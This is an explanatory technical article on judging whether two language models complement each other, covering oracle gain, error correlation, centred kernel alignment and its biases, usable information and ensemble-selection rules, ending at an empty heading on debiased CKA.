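# Measuring whether two language models complement each other: representation similarity, error correlation and the convergence of frontier models

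## What the question is and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Dozens of developers now offer such models, and people who build on them often use more than one. They send each question to the model that seems more likely to get it right, let several models vote, or have one model check another's work. A *combiner* is any method that turns two models into one system. People use combiners in the hope that each model will correctly answer some questions that the other would get wrong.

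A pair costs more to run than a single model, and the combiner may need its own training. Even then, the pair may do no better than the stronger model alone. Someone with two strong models would therefore like to know, before combining them, whether the pair will beat the better one. People guess at the answer using two measurements that take little compute. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' internal states when they process the same inputs. Error correlation compares which questions the two models get wrong.

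### Where the question comes up

The most common setting is voting and routing. A router is a program that picks one model to answer each query. A majority vote returns the answer that most models gave. A cascade runs a cheap model first and moves on to an expensive one when the cheap model's confidence is low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studies all three with a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. Routers, votes and cascades are *selection combiners*, meaning that their final output is always an answer that one of the member models gave. A selection combiner therefore can't return the right answer if no member gave it.

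One model can also check another. In *Cool-Fusion*, Liu, Quan and colleagues have language models rerank each other's generated texts. The method needs no training, and because the models compare texts, they need not share a vocabulary. A checker is useful only where its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks, because if both share a misconception, the checker will accept the wrong answer.

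The third setting is more experimental and skips text altogether. A model's *hidden states* are the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output, and some researchers train a link that carries these numbers from one model into another. *XBridge* (2026) describes a link built from cross-attention, a component that lets the receiving model look up the parts of the sender's hidden states relevant to what it is computing. A continuous link of this kind transfers context but tends to lose exact names, numbers and rare words, so the system sends those through a separate channel. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) instead describes a link that writes into the receiver's key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that its attention mechanism consults at every token. Both models stay frozen in this method, meaning that training changes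 only the link, and each model holds evidence that the other lacks. This differs from a gap in skill, because two equally able models, or even two copies of one model, could help each other if they were given different documents.

### Layers, activations and representations

CKA works on representations, which are made up of a neural network's activations. A neural network consists of layers, each containing many simple units called artificial neurons. For a given input, every neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* compares looking at one layer to taking a snapshot of brain activity in one region at one moment. The list of all the layer's activations for that input is an *activation vector*, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

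A language model computes one such vector at every layer for every token in its input, so a model with 32 layers produces 640 vectors for a 20-token question. A *representation* is the vector at one chosen layer and one chosen token for a given input. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of each question. In its comparison of activations, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses one vector per word, calculated by averaging the last-token vectors from many snippets of text that end in that word. Whether two models have similar representations therefore depends on the choice of layer, token and input.

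Within a single model, similar inputs tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The vector for "dog" is close to the vector for "pet" and far from the one for "molasses". Vectors from two different models can't be meaningfully compared this way. They may have different numbers of entries, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates are arbitrary, so the fifth entry in A's vector has no particular counterpart in B's. Murphy and Brostow explain that if you apply any invertible change of coordinates at one layer and undo it in the layers that follow, the network still computes exactly the same function.

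Two models' representations can be compared even if the models use different coordinates. A researcher gives both models the same list of words, such as "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish", and measures how close each word's vector is to every other word's within each model. The researcher then compares the two sets of measurements. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "jellyfish" in both models, the models agree to that extent. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one standard method, condenses the comparison into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two patterns of similarity are identical except for scale.

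### The table of right and wrong

Measuring error correlation requires only a benchmark, not the models' internal states. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's *accuracy* is the share it answers correctly. For example, Usama and Chang tested 16 models on 800 problems, 200 each from established tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. Accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 80.1%.

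Developers usually publish accuracy alone, and for judging a pair accuracy alone is too little. One has to go back to the individual questions and see which model got which ones right. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions and two models, A and B:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

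A's accuracy is 0.80 and B's is 0.76. A is therefore the *best member*, the most accurate model in the combination. To justify using both models, the combination has to beat 0.80, not just B's accuracy or the average of the two.

Both models fail on 140 of the 1,000 questions, so the *joint failure rate* is 0.14. An ideal selector, which picks a right answer whenever either model has one, would succeed on the other 860, for an *oracle accuracy* of 0.86. The *oracle gain* is the oracle accuracy minus the better model's accuracy, or 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

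The same 0.06 also follows from counting A's errors. A gets 200 questions wrong, and B is also wrong on 140 of those but right on the other 60. Chen states the general identity that the oracle gain equals the share of questions the best member gets wrong, minus the joint failure rate. It holds for a pool of any size, where joint failure means that every model in the pool is wrong. The 100 questions that only A gets right do not affect the oracle gain. They do affect a real combiner, because each time it selects B's answer on one of them, it loses some of its gain from other questions.

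Routers, votes and cascades cannot exceed an accuracy of 0.86, because they pick one member's answer, and on some questions every member is wrong. Chen notes that this ceiling was well known in the study of classifier ensembles before language models existed, and proposes using it as a test before building a combiner. The test grades both models on a sample of questions and counts their joint failures to find the most that any selection combiner could add. If 60 extra right answers per thousand would not justify the cost of a second model, there is no need to train a router. The ceiling does not apply to a trained link between hidden states, because the linked system can produce an answer that neither model would have given by itself.

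The two accuracies barely constrain the joint failure rate. With A at 0.80 and B at 0.76, the number of questions that both get wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 200. The oracle gain would be 0.20 if B answered all of A's 200 mistakes correctly, and zero if B got them all wrong too.

A positive oracle gain also does not mean that a simple combiner will achieve it. For example, voting does not help with two models, because there is no majority when they disagree. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of language models on bioengineering questions, forms its votes from three, five or seven models and settles ties in favour of the most accurate member. With only A and B, that rule would return A's answer on every question and score exactly 0.80. A combiner for two models needs more information about which model to trust on each question.

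All four counts in the table also depend on how the answers are graded. Chen at first scored multiple-choice answers with a program that looked for the first letter of the reply, and it misread long replies. Regrading the same answers changed the accuracy of one model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 0.26, and accuracies across the pool by 0.05 on average. An error of 0.05 is almost as large as the oracle gain in the example above.

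### The usual recipe

The method for judging a pair of models in advance uses two measurements. The first is the CKA between the two models' representations of a shared set of inputs. The second is the correlation between their scores on a benchmark, with each answer marked right or wrong. Under this method, a pair counts as complementary if both numbers are low.

It is attractive mostly because it takes little computing time and money. Usama and Chang report using about 30 hours of graphics processor time for their entire study. Chen paid roughly 47 dollars for the core experiments on 15 current models.

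The CKA part of the recipe has precedents in work on image models. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021) upgrades an image search system by storing a second set of features next to the old model's, and uses CKA "as a measure of complementarity" between the two. Features from a model trained by a quite different method had a CKA of only 0.27 with the old ones, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for more closely related models, and adding them worked very well. *DiTMoS* (2024), which concerns tiny classifiers that run on microcontrollers, also treats low CKA as a sign of diversity. It reports a "union accuracy", the share of samples that at least one model classifies correctly, which is the same as oracle accuracy.

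For language models, error correlation is the more familiar measure. Chen describes the average pairwise error correlation as the single diagnostic practitioners use to decide whether a mixture of models is worthwhile. *BioEVAL* plots the accuracy of its voting ensembles against Cohen's kappa, a related measure of how much two models agree, beyond chance, on which questions they get right.

Both measurements can make a useless partner look like a good one. In the image search study, a second set of features that were all zeros had very low CKA with the old model and contributed nothing. In the bioengineering benchmark, some models showed almost no agreement with the competent ones about which questions they got right, but they were too inaccurate to be of much use in a vote. Choosing a pair by these measurements therefore makes sense only when both models are already good. Even then, the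 use of CKA is disputed, and Usama and Chang advise against the practice of choosing ensemble members by low CKA.

### Closed models keep their hidden states

Computing CKA requires the hidden states of both models. Anyone with the hardware can record these by running an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. Most of the best-known frontier models are *closed-weight*, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as accessible to outsiders only through an API (an interface that accepts queries and returns outputs) or similar means. Their developers do not release hidden states.

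Even outside safety evaluators, who have a strong claim to see a model's activations, often cannot. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels. Black-box access means sending queries and examining outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, which can include activations, and white-box access opens the whole system. CKA would need only grey-box access, but developers often give outside safety evaluators only black-box access. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) still asked for intermediate activations on evaluators' behalf, while noting that Anthropic had manipulated internal representations of its own models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in its safety tests.

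Developers have reasons to be reluctant. Charnock and colleagues point out that a determined outsider can infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens, and that deeper access could help someone recover its parameters. They think controlled interfaces could reduce the risk. Computing CKA between two rival closed models would require both developers to agree to such an arrangement and run their models on the same inputs.

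Researchers usually apply the two parts of the recipe to different models. Murphy and Brostow compare internal geometry across 45 open-weight models, and the largest of their language models has 32 billion parameters. Chen's pool includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the error analysis needed only their answers. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same division within its method, using hidden representations for models that expose them and only outputs for the rest. Usama and Chang are an exception because they recorded both hidden states and right-or-wrong marks for the same 16 open models, but those models date from 2023 and 2024.

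How much a lack of access to hidden states matters depends on what one wants to build. Anyone who can link two models' hidden states can also compute CKA on them. Someone who wants to route between two closed models through their APIs can compare only their errors, and has to infer from open models how similar their internal representations are.

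## What it means for one model to complement another

The *functional complementarity* of model B to model A is the share of questions in a given set that A alone gets wrong but a given combiner, using both models, gets right. The combiner can also do harm, measured as the share of questions on which it replaces A's right answer with a wrong one. If A is the more accurate model, complementarity minus harm is the *realised gain*, which equals the accuracy of the combination minus the accuracy of A.

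In the invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, only B was right on 60 and only A was right on 100. If a router picks B on 45 of the 60 and, by mistake, on 20 of the 100, the complementarity is 0.045 and the harm is 0.020. The realised gain is the difference, 0.025, out of an oracle gain of 0.06.

### The combiner, the task and the baseline

A combiner with less information can gain nothing from using the same two models instead of A alone. Suppose every question is a yes-or-no question, errors are equally common whichever answer is right, and the combiner sees only the two answers. It can then do no better than follow A every time, which is also what a vote does if ties go to A. To improve on A, it would need more information, such as the subject of the question or how confident each model is.

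Whether two models complement each other also depends on the questions they are given. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-14B and the larger Qwen3-32B, on 16 benchmarks. The smaller model did better on a set of mathematics problems (0.816 against 0.774) and the larger one on a test of causal common sense (0.94 against 0.90). Choosing the higher-scoring model for each benchmark in hindsight would give an average of 0.759, compared with 0.747 for the larger model alone. On any single benchmark, though, this method would do no better than the higher-scoring model, because it would use that model for every question.

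Complementarity also depends on which model you start with. B can correct at most 60 of A's errors, but A can correct 100 of B's. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) calls an ensemble's best member a deliberately stringent baseline, and in practice people don't always know which member is best. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and graded it on the other half, the share of three-model votes that beat it rose from about 10% to 19%.

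### Nested competence

Two models can differ a great deal without complementing each other. Suppose B is replaced by a weaker model, N, which gets 600 questions right, all of them among the 800 that A gets right. N's competence is then *nested* in A's. Exactly one of A and N is right on 200 questions, compared with 160 for A and B. But the oracle gain is zero because N is never right where A is wrong.

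Two models disagree when exactly one of them is right. The oracle gain for any pair is half the difference between their disagreement rate and their accuracy gap. For A and B this is (0.16 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.06, and for A and N it is (0.20 − 0.20) / 2 = 0, because A and N disagree only where A is right and N is wrong. A difference in accuracy always produces some disagreement, and only disagreement beyond that amount can help a selector.

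Measures of *diversity*, the usual term in ensemble research for how much the members' errors differ, often lack this correction. Kim examined five such measures on 31,900 groups of two to four models, drawn from a pool of 30. One, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong. It ranked groups of three in almost the same order as their average error rate did (rank correlation 0.99). In the invented benchmark, strict diversity is 0.40 for A and N but only 0.30 for A and B, so anyone using it to choose a partner for A would choose N.

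*Dissimilarity* of internal representations is a separate property, because two models can reach the same answers through quite different internal states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines the relation precisely. It calls two representations representationally similar if both contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if both contain the same information about the right answer. The paper proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. The reverse does not hold, because two models may discard different details that don't matter for the task. For example, one might discard capitalization and the other line breaks, and both could still solve the same equations. Under these strict definitions, we can't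 tell from a difference between two representations whether either model could help the other.

Fan and colleagues offer some evidence on nesting in real models. They pad a smaller model with extra parameters until it matches the shape of a larger one, then take a weighted average of the two. Among the older Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter version beat the 14-billion one on 13 of 16 benchmarks, and the best merged model improved on it by only 0.010 on average. In the Qwen3 pair, the smaller model won on 6 of 16, and merging added 0.027. They conclude that merging helps most when the models' strengths overlap without nesting.

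The pattern is as expected, but the evidence for it is weak. Benchmark averages can't show whether one model correctly answers every question the other does, and the reported merges are the best of several mixing ratios. Some of the improvement may also come from something other than the second model. In one control, Fan and colleagues added random noise to a 3-billion-parameter model instead of the larger model's weights. This raised its score on a test of logical entailment from 0.643 to 0.657, while merging raised it to 0.726.

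### Information about the right answer

Information theory gives a definition that doesn't depend on any particular combiner. Write Y for the right answer, and A and B for whatever the combiner receives from each model, such as an answer or a representation. The *mutual information* I(Y; A) is the average amount by which seeing A reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information in both models together is

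I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A).

The last term is what B adds for someone who already has A. A and B are functionally similar, in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, when this term is zero and stays zero if the two are swapped.

A second model can provide information about which answers are right without increasing the number of questions answered correctly. Suppose again that the questions are yes-or-no, with both answers equally common and errors spread evenly between them. If N disagrees with A, A is certainly right. If N agrees, A is right on 600 of 800 questions. N's answer therefore changes how confident one should be in A's answer, which provides 0.073 bits per question, but A's answer is always more likely to be right than the alternative. By the same calculation, B provides only 0.023 bits, although B is the one with a positive oracle gain. N's information is useful to someone who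 can decline to answer or ask a third model when in doubt, but not to someone who has to choose between the two models' answers.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits the total further, using the partial information decomposition. *Redundant* information is available from either A or B alone, *unique* information from only one of them, and *synergistic* information only from the two together. I(Y; A) is the sum of A's unique information and the redundant information. What B adds, I(Y; B | A), is the sum of B's unique information and the synergistic information.

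One of Williams and Beer's examples contains unique, redundant and synergistic information. There are three equally likely answers, 0, 1 and 2. A shows whether the answer is 2, and B shows whether it is 1. Each alone provides 0.918 bits, and together they provide all 1.585 bits needed to identify the answer. Williams and Beer find that a third of a bit is unique to A and a third is unique to B. Another third is synergy, because confirming that the answer is 0 requires both. The other 0.585 bits are redundant.

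The exclusive-or case consists of nothing but synergy. A holds one random bit and B holds another, and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose each model gives its own bit as its answer:

| A's bit and answer | B's bit and answer | Right answer | Is either model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |

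Each model is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and I(Y; A) and I(Y; B) are both zero. A combiner that compares the two bits is always right, so I(Y; B | A) is one bit. But an ideal selector would reach only 75%, because both answers are wrong in the last row. Such pairs are most likely to occur when the two models have different evidence, for instance when each has read a different document and the answer depends on both.

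Researchers still disagree about how to make the split. Williams and Beer measure redundancy by averaging, over the possible answers, the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B provide about each one. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture what redundancy means and proposes a geometric measure instead. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that a further set of measures does not extend to a non-negative decomposition for more than two sources. It also uses the term "complementary information" for the synergistic part alone, which is narrower than functional complementarity. The disagreement does not affect I(Y; B | A) itself, because its parts must add up to it in every version of the split.

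### Both models read the same prompt

In the exclusive-or case, A and B start from different evidence, but usually both models read the same prompt. Suppose a combiner works on their internal states, and A's representation preserves the whole prompt. Someone with unlimited computing power could then reconstruct the prompt from A's representation and run B on it to obtain B's representation, which is a fixed function of the prompt. I(Y; B | A) is therefore exactly zero, no matter how much better B is at the task.

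Suppose A and B are asked for the smallest prime factor of a very long number. A's states contain the number, and the number determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense A's states contain all the information about the answer, even if A gets it wrong. B's states add no information, even if B has worked out the factor. Stored knowledge doesn't increase the mutual information either, for example when B has learned the capital of a small country and A has not, because a model's trained parameters are constants rather than random quantities that could carry information.

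Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that language models preserve their prompts. A function is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in a standard text-generating transformer, any two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, a cap on prompt length, random starting parameters and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Two different prompts then share a vector only for parameter settings that have probability zero at the start, and training does not move the model onto those settings.

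Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that shared a vector. They then built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors at all token positions. Recovering the prompt efficiently from the last token's vector alone remains an open problem.

This is compatible with *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), which points out that a transformer's building blocks map different inputs to the same output, so the models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. Text is such a set, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens, whereas the building blocks accept any vector.

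Rounding is a more serious limit. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues list quantisation (storing numbers at coarse precision) among the ways to produce collisions. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows 2^68,000 different prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token vector. This hardly matters for a benchmark question of a few hundred tokens, and it is safest to assume that A's states contain the question.

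The problem does not arise for combiners that receive only answers. Many prompts lead to the answer "yes", so nobody can reconstruct the prompt from it, and B's answer can carry information that A's answer lacks. A trained link between hidden states, however, requires a measure that accounts for what B has computed and learned.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a *predictive family*, V, which is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. For example, V could be the set of all linear classifiers. The paper motivates this definition with an encrypted message. The message contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

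The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average loss that any method in the family achieves, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The *usable information* is the reduction in loss from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

If the family contains every possible method, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the idea to testing datasets, describes a computed feature as making existing information more usable without adding any.

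The information B adds for a limited reader is H_V(Y | A) − H_V(Y | A, B). It is large in the factoring example because a simple reader can't factor the number but can pick out a factor that B has already computed. This quantity is the information-theoretic counterpart of functional complementarity for linked models, and its definition includes the combiner as the reader.

Making the reader more powerful can raise or lower B's contribution. With the two exclusive-or bits, a linear reader that weighs each bit separately can do no better than give both answers a probability of one half, so B adds nothing. A slightly more flexible reader can compare the bits, so B adds a full bit of information. In the factoring example, a more powerful reader lowers B's contribution, because a reader that can factor the number itself gains nothing from B. Almudévar and Ortega make a similar point about similarity,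 that two representations can be different for a rigid reader and equivalent for a more flexible one.

A researcher can also estimate usable information in practice by training the best reader the family allows on A's states alone, training another on A's and B's states together, and comparing their losses on questions that neither reader has seen. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for such estimates, which typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for richer families, since a very flexible reader can overfit. The estimate is still a difference in log loss, so, as with N's 0.073 bits, it may not lead to more right answers.

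### A rule for choosing members

Ordinary mutual information is enough when the combiner sees only answers. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) use it to choose an ensemble for a user who can query only a few models from a pool for each question. Their rule starts with the most informative model and then repeatedly adds whichever remaining model has the largest I(Y; new model | models chosen so far). They estimate these quantities by counting answers on questions with known answers. A lookup table then maps each pattern of model answers to the verdict that was most often right for that pattern.

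If the models' errors are independent, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best choice is simply the most accurate models. Any reason to do otherwise has to come from dependence between the errors. In that case, and if errors are equally likely whatever the right answer is, a new model's contribution equals

information in its own answers − overlap with the answers already collected + dependence between its errors and theirs.

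The formula adds a term for correlated errors, which is surprising because such errors are supposed to be bad. However, they also increase the overlap, which the formula subtracts. On yes-or-no questions, the net effect is 0.205 − 0.366 + 0.184 = 0.023 bits for B as a partner to A, and 0.029 − 0.278 + 0.322 = 0.073 bits for N. The rule would therefore select N, the nested partner, because its errors are so strongly tied to A's that its answers indicate when A is reliable. This could help once a third model is added, but with only two models, neither partner improves on A.

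Selecting models for accuracy and low overlap without the error term works badly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this simpler criterion selected GPT-4.1-nano third, although that model ranked 12th of 13 with an accuracy of 69.2%. The full rule selected Kimi-K2, which had an accuracy of 82.1%. On a set of medical questions, the full rule's error rate with five models was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs, so querying four more models reduced the error rate by roughly half a percentage point.

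Turkmen and colleagues explain why adding models stops helping by means of a simple model of errors, a Gaussian copula. Each question gives each model a hidden score, part of which is common to all the models, and a model errs when its score falls below a threshold set by its error rate. If every model has accuracy α and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, then even an unlimited number of models has an error rate of

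Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. The average correlation on the medical questions was 0.55. With that value and an accuracy of 80%, the error rate would never fall below 12.8%. If the scores were independent it would fall to zero. When Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to real answers, allowing each pair its own correlation, it closely reproduced how often several models failed at once.

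The rule's assumptions limit its use. It assumes that all questions are true-or-false, so Turkmen and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into one true and one false statement, and told the models to answer in a single word without reasoning. The formula also assumes that errors don't depend on the right answer, which is false of any model that tends to answer "true". This assumption rules out the exclusive-or case, in which the two models' errors together determine the answer and the whole bit of information is in a correction term that the formula omits. Turkmen and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by computing the conditional information directly. Even so, a rule that adds one model at a time would select neither exclusive-or model, because each appears to add nothing until the other is included.

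The lookup table also needs many graded questions. For 12 models it has 4,096 patterns, and the medical experiments had about 6,700 statements to fill them. Many patterns were rare or never occurred, and using all 12 models gave worse results than using five.

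## What centred kernel alignment measures and what it misses

Unlike estimating usable information, computing CKA requires no graded questions or trained reader. However, a few strong patterns in the activations can determine almost the entire score.

### From activations to a score

The calculation starts with n inputs, such as benchmark questions, and one chosen layer and token position in each model. A's activations form a matrix X with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per neuron. B's activations form a matrix Z with n rows and q columns. The widths p and q can differ, but corresponding rows of X and Z must come from the same input.

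The researcher then *centres* the activations by subtracting each column's average from its entries, so that every neuron's average across the inputs is zero. Each row then describes how one input differs from the average input.

The centred matrices give two *Gram matrices*, K = XXᵀ and L = ZZᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Both are n × n, whatever the widths of the layers. K_ij is the dot product of A's vectors for inputs i and j. It is positive if the two inputs shift A's activations away from the average in similar directions, and negative if in opposite directions.

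CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each matrix read as one long list of n² numbers:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

Suppose the inputs are the words "dog", "cat" and "jellyfish", and each layer has a single neuron. After centring, A's neuron has activations 1, 1 and −2, so it represents "dog" and "cat" identically. B's has 2, −1 and −1, so it represents "cat" and "jellyfish" identically.

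| Pair of inputs | Entry in K | Entry in L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dog | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| cat, cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| jellyfish, jellyfish | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| dog, cat | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| dog, jellyfish | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| cat, jellyfish | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Each pair of different words appears twice in a Gram matrix, so the products add up to 9 + 2 × 0 = 9. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 36, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25.

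An equivalent form compares neurons instead of inputs. Its numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between each neuron's column in A and each neuron's column in B. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it can't be negative because this numerator is a sum of squares. With one neuron on each side, CKA is the squared correlation, here 0.5² = 0.25.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, developed the score for a different purpose, which was to find good kernels for learning methods that need them. A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. They compared each candidate kernel's Gram matrix with a matrix built from the correct labels. An earlier measure did this without centring, and it could fail badly. On one dataset, the uncentred score had a correlation of −0.45 with the candidate kernels' accuracy, while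 the centred score had a correlation of 0.95.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used the same score to compare one neural network with another. This measures only how similar the two networks are, whereas comparing a network with the labels measures how well it fits a task.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting parameters. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. CKA's advantage was much smaller on transformers, the architecture behind language models, where every method did reasonably well and one version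 of CCA was among the best two.

### Rotation, scaling and stretching

Rotating a model's activation space, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its activations by one number does not change CKA. Rotation and reordering preserve every dot product, and the division in the formula cancels the common factor.

CKA changes when some directions are stretched more than others, even though an invertible change of coordinates need not alter what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues justify this sensitivity by proving that any score that ignores all such changes must take the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. For a layer of 4,096 neurons and a test of 200 questions, such a score could not distinguish one full-rank representation from another.

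They also argue that the amount of variance along each direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starts tend to have similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent makes progress along those directions first.

### Large directions dominate

A Gram matrix can be broken down into *eigenvectors*, each with an *eigenvalue*. An eigenvector here is a pattern across the inputs, such as high values for mathematics questions and low values for the rest. Its eigenvalue is the amount of variation in the activations that follows this pattern. If K has eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues λ_i, and L has eigenvectors v_j with eigenvalues μ_j, then

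CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² × Σ μ_j²).

The squared overlap (u_i · v_j)² is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The formula weights each overlap by the product of the two patterns' eigenvalues. A pattern that accounts for a hundredth as much variation as the leading one in both models therefore has a ten-thousandth of the weight.

This makes it easy to construct a pair with a high score in which each model has something the other lacks. Suppose both models share one pattern with eigenvalue 100, perhaps the difference between mathematics and history questions. Each also has a private pattern with eigenvalue 1, and the two private patterns are uncorrelated. A's might separate valid from invalid proofs, and B's true from false dates. Then

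CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999.

A combiner that reads both models' states could use the proofs pattern from A and the dates pattern from B. Adding more private patterns barely changes CKA. If each model had 100 of them, all uncorrelated and each with eigenvalue 1, half of each model's variation would be private and CKA would still be 0.99.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose both models have the same two patterns, with eigenvalues 100 and 1 in A but 1 and 100 in B. Then

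CKA = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.02.

The two representations contain identical information. Multiplying one of B's directions by 10 and dividing the other by 10 gives B the same Gram matrix as A, and a linear reader can learn this rescaling. B's states therefore add no information for a reader that already has A's.

Two older measures that Kornblith and colleagues discuss give quite different values for these pairs. Linear regression measures the share of A's variation that is predictable from B's activations. Mean squared CCA gives all directions equal weight and then averages the overlaps.

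| | CKA | Linear regression | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large shared pattern, one small private pattern each | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Same two patterns, sizes swapped | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CCA gives the more sensible value in both rows, but it is a poor replacement for CKA on real data. The theorem rules it out for wide layers, and it gives a direction of pure noise as much weight as the most important one. CKA gives small directions little weight, so it is robust to noisy ones but also overlooks useful ones.

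### Unrelated models can score 0.91

All this assumes the researcher knows the eigenvalues and overlaps exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of inputs, which inflates the standard score.

Suppose the activations of A and B are independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in each of p directions for A and q directions for B. The models have nothing in common, so the score ought to be zero. A diagonal entry of K is an input's dot product with itself and is close to p. The other entries average zero, with variance p. The squared entries of K therefore add up to about np² from the diagonal and n²p from everything else. In the numerator, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, but each of the n diagonal products is about pq. This gives

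CKA ≈ npq / √((np² + n²p)(nq² + n²q)) = 1 / √((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)).

With 200 inputs and 2,000 directions in each model, the result is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Getting it below 0.1 would take more than 18,000 inputs. The three-word example has the same problem on a small scale, because its whole numerator came from comparing each word with itself.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so p and q are *effective dimensions* rather than neuron counts. The effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along each direction. It equals the number of directions if all the variances are equal, but is only 1.02 for two directions with variances of 100 and 1. Inflation is therefore smaller for activations with a few dominant directions, but these are also the activations in which CKA misses the most.

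Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrated the problem on random matrices in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The approximation above predicts that the score will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 as columns are added, although every matrix is noise. Standard CKA did depend heavily on the number of columns, while a corrected version stayed at zero.

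They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, from people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the brain data so that it no longer matched the pictures barely changed standard CKA for the scans and made no difference for MEG. Corrected CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For the matched data, it was slightly positive for the scans but showed no alignment for MEG. Someone relying on standard CKA would have reported a resemblance unrelated to the pictures.

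### Debiased CKA and its limits

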